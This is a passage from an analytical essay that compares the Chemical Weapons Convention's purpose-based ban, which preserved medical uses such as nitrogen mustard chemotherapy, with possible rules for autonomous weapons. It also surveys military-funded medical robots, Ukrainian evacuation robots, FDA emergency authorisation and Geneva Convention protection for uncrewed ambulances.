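The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine how closely inspectors watch them. The annex reproduced by the Parliament of Canada states that these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so the treaty covers a newly invented poison even if it isn't listed. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, includes nerve agents such as sarin, and also the nitrogen mustards that Goodman and colleagues gave their patients.

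The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the limits for Schedule 1 chemicals. The last column of the table converts them into courses of treatment to show their scale, using the Cleveland Clinic's dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight on each of four days. A course for a 70-kilogram patient is therefore 28 milligrams.

| Who | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Declarations and inspections? | Equivalent courses |
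|---|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yes | 36 million |
| A larger medical or research facility | 10 kg a year | Yes | 360,000 |
| A small medical or research laboratory | Under 100 g a year | No | Up to 3,600 |

A country may also run one small-scale plant within its national limit, and one facility that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. Governments must declare what each inspected facility made, used and stored in the past year, and what it expects to make in the next. Inspectors visit to check that the declared amounts are correct, and they can install monitoring instruments. At facilities other than the small-scale plant, they also check that the amounts fit the stated need and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

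A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the convention, which cannot pass them on. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. States later relaxed the notice rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates the change to October 1999. For medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less, governments now only have to give notice by the time of the transfer. The original rules had evidently hindered some legitimate work, and states fixed the problem without weakening the ban.

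The limits allow ample medical use because medical doses are so small compared with military stockpiles. According to HistoryNet, the *John Harvey* alone carried at least 54 tonnes of mustard gas, at least 54 times the one tonne a country may now hold. One tonne could still hurt a great many people, so the treaty also needs the inspections.

### Botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that paralyses muscles, has a similar history. American scientists purified it during the Second World War for the biological weapons programme at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Edward Schantz, one of the programme's scientists, later supplied it to Alan Scott, an eye surgeon in San Francisco, who used tiny injections to relax the muscles that pull a squinting eye out of line. American regulators approved the drug, now widely known as Botox, in 1989. But the German doctor Justinus Kerner had suggested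 medical uses for the poison in the 1820s, long before any army took an interest. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so Scott's work was legal. Unlike the chemical treaty, the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

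### Would the medicine have come anyway?

The cancer drug would probably have been developed without the military programme, but later. The evidence from gassed soldiers and from Berenblum's mice was public, but nobody turned it into a working treatment until the government paid for research on war gases. This counts in favour of the programme.

Other researchers, however, were already looking for cancer drugs. In the Cancer History Project interview *Vince DeVita on the history of chemotherapy*, the oncologist dates the first major screening programme to around 1935. In 1948 the pathologist Sidney Farber reported that aminopterin, a drug related to the vitamin folic acid, brought temporary remissions in children with acute leukaemia (Upadhyay, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *Dr. Sidney Farber (1903-1973)*). The mustard results may have encouraged Farber, but aminopterin did not come from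 a weapon, so chemotherapy had at least one other way to begin.

Secrecy in the military programme cancelled out some of the time its funding had saved. J.D.'s tumour disappeared in September 1942, but most doctors could not read about nitrogen mustard until April 1946. The British kept their own results secret until 1947.

By most accounts, Yale was looking for ways to treat gas casualties, not to make better weapons, although Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pioneers in chemotherapy* describes the contract as covering new chemical warfare agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research on protection, so if it had existed in 1942, Goodman and Gilman could have done much the same work legally. It would also have allowed British scientists to develop dimercaprol, their wartime antidote to lewisite, another blistering gas. Doctors still use dimercaprol for arsenic and mercury poisoning.

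### Counting the failures

People remember nitrogen mustard because it worked as a cancer drug. Judging whether weapons research is a good way to discover medicines would require counting the many programmes that produced none, which nobody seems to have done. Even Yale's programme started with a different gas, phosgene, which led to no comparable drug.

A full account would also include the harm. The University of Alberta's *Exposing the painful paradox of mustard gas* (2017) reports that the Allies tested mustard gas on 7,000 people in Britain and 2,500 in Canada, and that American researchers ran such tests too. The casualties at Bari also count, since they came from a weapon the United States had made and shipped but never used.

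The money could also have gone directly to medicine. In 1955 the US Congress set aside $5 million for a national centre to screen substances for activity against tumours, and the centre tested more than 11,000 in its first five years. HistoryNet reports that disagreements over methods limited its early results, so searching directly didn't guarantee success either. But direct medical research is the fairer comparison, because a government that gives up a weapons programme can still fund research.

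Medical discoveries can also lead to weapons. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* describes how arsenic, an ancient medicine, gave doctors a treatment for syphilis in the early twentieth century, and how armies then adopted related compounds as war gases. The argument that weapons research deserves funding because it can unexpectedly produce medicines would also imply that we should worry about medical research because it can unexpectedly produce weapons, and few people would accept that.

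### What a ban by purpose can do for software

A state can give up a chemical as a weapon and keep it as a medicine. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and in 2013 American regulators approved a new nitrogen mustard gel for a lymphoma of the skin. *Therapeutic Potential of Nitrogen Mustard Based Hybrid Molecules* confirms that doctors still use this family of drugs, but many of the newer ones, such as cyclophosphamide, are not on the convention's Schedule 1, so they are weaker evidence than the gel. The convention's paperwork may also have discouraged some research without anyone hearing about it.

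The example provides less evidence about whether such a ban stops the weapon. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017.

Negotiators could write a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Software that recognises people would count as part of a weapon unless its owner intended it for a permitted purpose, such as braking a car or finding survivors after an earthquake. That would protect civilian users as well as the chemical treaty protects hospitals. The second condition, on types and quantities, would be difficult to apply to software. A hospital needs grams of nitrogen mustard and an army needs tonnes, so an inspector can learn a good deal about a stockpile's purpose by weighing it. But a rescue service and an army can each start from one copy of the software, so quantity wouldn't help an inspector tell them apart.

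A country secretly turning its medical nitrogen mustard into an arsenal would also have to make far more of it, which takes time and equipment that inspectors might notice. But an army can copy rescue software onto drones it already owns.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel, because bacteria multiply. A laboratory can keep a small sample for vaccine research and grow a large stock from it later, so the amount it holds is little evidence of its plans. Software can be copied faster than bacteria can grow, so an autonomous weapons treaty that judged systems only by their intended purpose would have a worse version of the Biological Weapons Convention's main weakness.

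## Medical robots and drones from military programmes

Wartime research on nitrogen mustard led to a cancer treatment, although nobody funded it for that purpose. Military agencies now fund medical robots deliberately, and want some of them to work without a doctor. But a person still controls nearly all the devices that have helped patients so far, and none of these devices has to be allowed to choose human targets in order to do its medical work.

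### Who uses the medical argument

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) argues most openly that military work on medical robots will benefit civilians. *Surgical*, its web page for a $3.5 million contest in robotic trauma surgery, predicts "a profound impact on civilian healthcare", for instance in remote areas. Companies have a commercial reason to agree, because DARPA expects makers of surgical robots to join the teams it funds, and the teams must estimate their profits in both civilian and military markets.

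These are arguments for medical robots, and DARPA doesn't use them to defend weapons. Kurzweil came closer to doing so when he warned that a broad ban on dangerous technologies would lead to deaths, but he was writing about research. American diplomats in Geneva defend autonomous weapons mostly with a non-medical argument, that the weapons can reduce harm to civilians.

States have protected civilian technology in more general terms. One of the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019 is that their work "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". A working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) repeats this principle word for word. It surely covers medical uses, though it doesn't mention them, and it doesn't protect weapons.

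The principle has little legal force. *A critical commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, shows that the parties affirmed all eleven principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) treats the eleven as a single framework in which each reinforces the others. On that reading, a state can't cite peaceful uses to escape the first principle, that the law of war applies fully to all weapons.

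### Surgery at a distance

In the 1990s DARPA funded work on remote surgery at SRI International, a Californian research institute, hoping that surgeons could operate on wounded soldiers from a safe place. Intuitive Surgical licensed SRI's technology and developed the da Vinci robot, which American regulators cleared for abdominal surgery in 2000. Surgeons have since used such systems in millions of operations, according to GSMinfo. The surgeons normally sit a few metres from the patient, so the idea has benefited civilian hospitals far more than field hospitals.

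A surgeon controls a da Vinci robot's instruments from a console. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026.

A da Vinci surgical robot weighs about 800 kilograms, which makes it hard to take to a war. Researchers at the University of California San Diego recently used 27-kilogram humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two anaesthetised pigs, with a surgeon directing every movement remotely. Both operations succeeded, with one minor bleed, but the team had to recalibrate the robots partway through, and the operations took longer than with specialised equipment. The main medical reason for letting a robot do more by itself is that the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's could be dangerous over long distances, and in a war jamming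 could cut the link completely.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladders

In July 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University, with colleagues at Stanford, published the best-known experiment in autonomous surgery. Their robot, SRT-H, performed one phase of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. This phase has 17 steps, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*.

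According to The Compute Optimist's *What If Surgical Expertise Could Be Everywhere?*, the researchers trained the software on 17 hours of recorded demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. They then tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and it completed all 17 steps on each one, correcting its own movements.

The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but the sample is small. A robot that fails 31 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05), so the experiment can't rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept.

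Dead tissue also doesn't bleed, breathe or go into shock, and nobody could check whether a clip would have leaked a week later. The robot did not open the abdomen or cut the gallbladder away from the liver. The experiment shows that software can carry out a long sequence of delicate steps on organs that differ from one another, but not that a patient would survive the operation or do as well as with a surgeon.

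In 2022 STAR, an earlier robot from the same laboratory, joined the cut ends of the small intestine in four live pigs. Axel Krieger, who developed it, said that it got significantly better results than human surgeons. But STAR needed marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a plan fixed in advance. SRT-H could adapt much more freely, though it operated only on organs outside the body.

### Finding the wounded

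DARPA's Triage Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2026, tested whether machines can find casualties and judge their injuries before medics reach them. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team, RoboScout, won the final in Texas in November. Its drones and robot dogs search with cameras, radar and microphones, and measure vital signs such as heart rate and breathing. Medics give the treatment, using coloured markers on their tablets to see who needs help most urgently.

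*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal last summer with about two dozen victims of a staged 13-vehicle pile-up. Two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes to find and assess them before the medics went in. The US Air Force is discussing a similar system for places where chemicals might injure the medics too.

The machines still appear unreliable, judging by the published scores. In the 2025 round, teams gained points for each injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong answers. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, the winning team, DART, scored 728 points, RoboScout 630, and the bottom two 36 and 0. DART earned 536 points in one scenario and only 192 in the other. The scores don't measure how many badly hurt people a system would have missed, and the casualties were actors and manikins. The 2026 final included an exercise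 that scored how well machines and medics worked together, and DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said afterwards that teams of machines and medics had outperformed the alternatives.

### Stopping bleeding without a surgeon

DARPA wants to go much further, with a robot that stops bleeding inside the abdomen and pelvis, where a tourniquet doesn't work. Its call for proposals, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (MASH, 2025), sets aside about $32.4 million for three years of work. The robot must stop the bleeding for at least 48 hours, to give the army time to get the casualty to a surgeon. A trained person can safely block the main artery by hand for less than 90 minutes.

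A medic would position the robot, change its instruments and give the patient blood. But DARPA requires the software to find the bleeding and decide whether and how to treat it. The agency prefers designs that need little monitoring by the medic.

DARPA estimates that 24 per cent of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable, and that torso bleeding contributed to 60 per cent of those. That is about 14 per cent of all battlefield deaths. MASH could prevent only some of them, because it excludes the chest and assumes that nobody can save a casualty who would bleed to death within 30 minutes.

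The programme seems to have no results yet. Teams had until late November 2025 to submit full proposals, and their first demonstration, detecting a bleed, is due after a year's work. They will test the robots on large animals in laboratories and will design the portable version only on paper. On the programme's web page, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage*, DARPA rules out research on human subjects and leaves any application for regulatory approval until later. The robotic surgery contest has no results either, because DARPA will not hold the scored event until March 2027.

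MASH has a military purpose beyond saving lives. More than 10 per cent of American soldiers evacuated for suspected torso bleeding in recent wars turned out not to have it. DARPA writes that getting such people back to service "would greatly increase force lethality". A robot that can rule out a bleed would spare them an unnecessary evacuation, but if it missed a bleed, the army might send a dying soldier back to his unit.

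### Evacuation robots in Ukraine

Ground robots with much less autonomy have already rescued many people in Ukraine. Drones watch the front so closely that medics and armoured vehicles often can't reach the wounded. Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt medics* describes three soldiers who waited more than a month before robots evacuated them.

Ukrainian ground robots carried out over 7,000 missions in January 2026, most of them to deliver supplies. Fedorov, then defence minister, said that six months earlier they had hardly ever evacuated anyone (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month*). *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives more than 25,000 missions for August and about 112,000 for the year up to early September. These totals combine supply runs with evacuations, so they don't show how many wounded soldiers the robots carried.

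Ukraine's Third Army Corps has reported evacuating more than 600 wounded soldiers in over 18,000 robot missions during its first year, or about one casualty for every 30 missions (Kohanets, *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*). At the same rate, the 112,000 missions would have evacuated about 3,700 people, though other units may use their robots quite differently.

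The journeys are dangerous. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal in 2025 that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to an FPV drone. Another soldier said that evacuations also needed artillery, drones and diversions to protect the casualty. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports that Russian drones and artillery now target the robots.

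A person typically drives the robot from a distance. Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground drone evacuates 9 wounded soldiers in Kharkiv oblast* lists remote control as one of its advantages. Taking the driver out of the vehicle saves medics' lives while keeping a human in control. The weak point is the radio link, because jamming it could leave a wounded soldier stranded in the open.

Drones can also carry blood to a medic, although reliable figures for Ukraine are hard to find. Civilian operators have more experience with blood deliveries. Zipline, an American company, has delivered blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016 with drones that fly planned routes by themselves.

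### Which freedoms help patients

The table compares what software decides in each device with what the patient gains from it.

| Device | What the software decides | Does the patient need this? |
|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci robot | Almost nothing | No, the surgeon is there |
| SRT-H | How to clip and cut | Not in a hospital with a surgeon |
| RoboScout | Where to look, and who seems worst hurt | Partly, because it can search before medics arrive |
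| MASH robot | Where the bleed is, and whether and how to treat it | Perhaps, if no surgeon is available even by radio |
| Ukrainian ground robot | Usually nothing | Only to get home if the link fails |
| Blood-delivery drone | How to follow its route | Yes, on long or jammed routes |

Some of these functions would be just as useful in a weapon. Software that drives a wounded soldier home through jamming could also drive explosives towards the enemy. Radar and heat cameras that find an injured person in rubble could find a soldier hiding in a ditch. A treaty that banned navigation without a link, or software that detects people, would therefore harm patients, but one that only banned letting software choose whom to attack would not.

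Medical robots can be developed without military money too. ARPA-H, a civilian agency in the US health department, is funding autonomous robots that treat strokes, because half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced care centre. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H funding will support teams to advance robotics stroke interventions* reports that the agency has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, more than five times the budget for MASH. Armies still have a reason to fund some of this research, because wounded soldiers may have to wait two days for a surgeon and few civilians do.

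### When no clinician can be reached

Suppose a soldier is bleeding internally, the nearest surgeon is two days away, and jamming rules out remote surgery. A machine may have to choose his treatment if he is to get any.

Even a mediocre robot could be worth using when no surgeon is available. In an invented example (MASH has not yet produced real numbers), 90 of 100 soldiers with suspected torso bleeding really are bleeding, and without treatment 45 of them die before they reach a surgeon. A robot that operates on all 100 cuts those deaths to 27 but kills one of the ten who weren't bleeding, so 28 people die instead of 45. If a surgeon were available and would lose only nine of the 100, using the robot instead would result in 19 more deaths. An army that used the robot to save money on surgeons would therefore lose the justification for using it.

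This resembles the military argument that a weapon must act alone when its link fails. But a casualty can benefit from the machine's decision and can agree to it before he deploys, while the person a weapon attacks can do neither. If the weapon does nothing, its commander loses a chance to attack but can often try again, whereas a soldier with an untreated bleed may die before there is another chance to treat him.

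The medical case still doesn't require removing every constraint. The medic beside the robot could keep the power to stop it, even if he isn't qualified to choose the treatment. The army could limit the robot to injuries it has handled well in tests and require a full record of each operation, which the surgeon who takes over would want anyway. DARPA allows MASH robots to produce such a record but doesn't require it.

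### Emergency rules for military medicine

American law already lets the armed forces use some medical products before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully approved them. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization for an unapproved drug or device, or for a new use of an approved one. An authorization for a military emergency used to require a heightened risk of attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, so the risk of attack with ordinary bullets and bombs did not qualify.

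Congress widened the rule in December 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* explains that the rule now also covers other agents that pose an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to American forces. Once the defense secretary determines that there is a military emergency, or a significant potential for one, the health secretary can allow emergency use, and the FDA decides on each product.

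The FDA must have reason to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. This is a lower standard than full approval. In July 2018, the FDA authorised freeze-dried plasma made by the French military, which medics can carry where they can't keep frozen plasma cold. Kelly (2018), in *Public Law 115-92*, thought this authorisation might not have been possible a year earlier.

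According to LexBlog's *New legislation increases access to medical products for military applications* (2017), the law replaced a proposal that would have relaxed the rules much further by letting the Pentagon bypass the FDA for some products. Under the law, the Pentagon can declare the emergency, but a different department decides whether the product is good enough to use. The Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons with no such outside check.

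People offered a product under an emergency authorization must normally be free to refuse it and be told so, but the president can waive the duty to tell soldiers if he determines in writing that telling them would conflict with national security. An emergency authorization could, in principle, allow a surgical robot to operate on wounded soldiers before a full human trial was complete. The FDA would then have to decide how much weight to give good results in pigs.

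### Whether a robot ambulance has legal protection

No treaty mentions uncrewed ambulances, but the ICRC defines a medical vehicle as any means of medical transport by land, with no requirement for a driver. A robot that an army uses only to carry the wounded should therefore have the same protection under the First Geneva Convention as an ordinary ambulance.

Many of Ukraine's robots would probably not qualify for protection on every trip. The law protects vehicles assigned exclusively to medical work, though the assignment may be temporary. A robot carrying ammunition to the front is a lawful target. It might gain protection for the return journey if the army reassigned it to carrying the wounded, but an enemy pilot would have trouble knowing it had been reassigned. A wounded soldier is protected in any vehicle, as long as he has stopped fighting.

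Armed robots make it harder for an enemy to recognise a robot ambulance. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes one that reportedly held a position for 45 days with a machine gun, and another that carried 12 anti-tank mines in an attack on Russian troops in a building. A red cross could help an enemy tell an ambulance from these, but an army that marks a robot with one has to stop using it for anything else. The US Army has had a similar argument over its rescue helicopters. Some officers want to remove the red crosses so that the helicopters can be armed, according to War on the Rocks' *For Humanity’s Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*.

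Medical aircraft face stricter rules than ground ambulances. The 1949 Geneva Convention protects them only while they fly at heights, times and on routes that both sides have agreed. The 1977 protocol dropped this condition over territory that an aircraft's own side controls, but near the front an aircraft without an agreement still flies at its own risk. A drone carrying a patient could leave the agreed route and lose its protection if it changes course by itself to avoid jamming.

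Rescue robots may also give armies new duties. The law requires armies to collect the enemy's wounded as well as their own, but lets them consider the danger to the rescuers. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* argues that robots challenge this allowance because they can fetch casualties without stretcher-bearers. It cites Grille, a drone that Germany is developing to carry the wounded by air. An army with many such machines would find it harder to justify leaving wounded enemy soldiers to die, though it could still argue that it needed the machines for its own wounded first.
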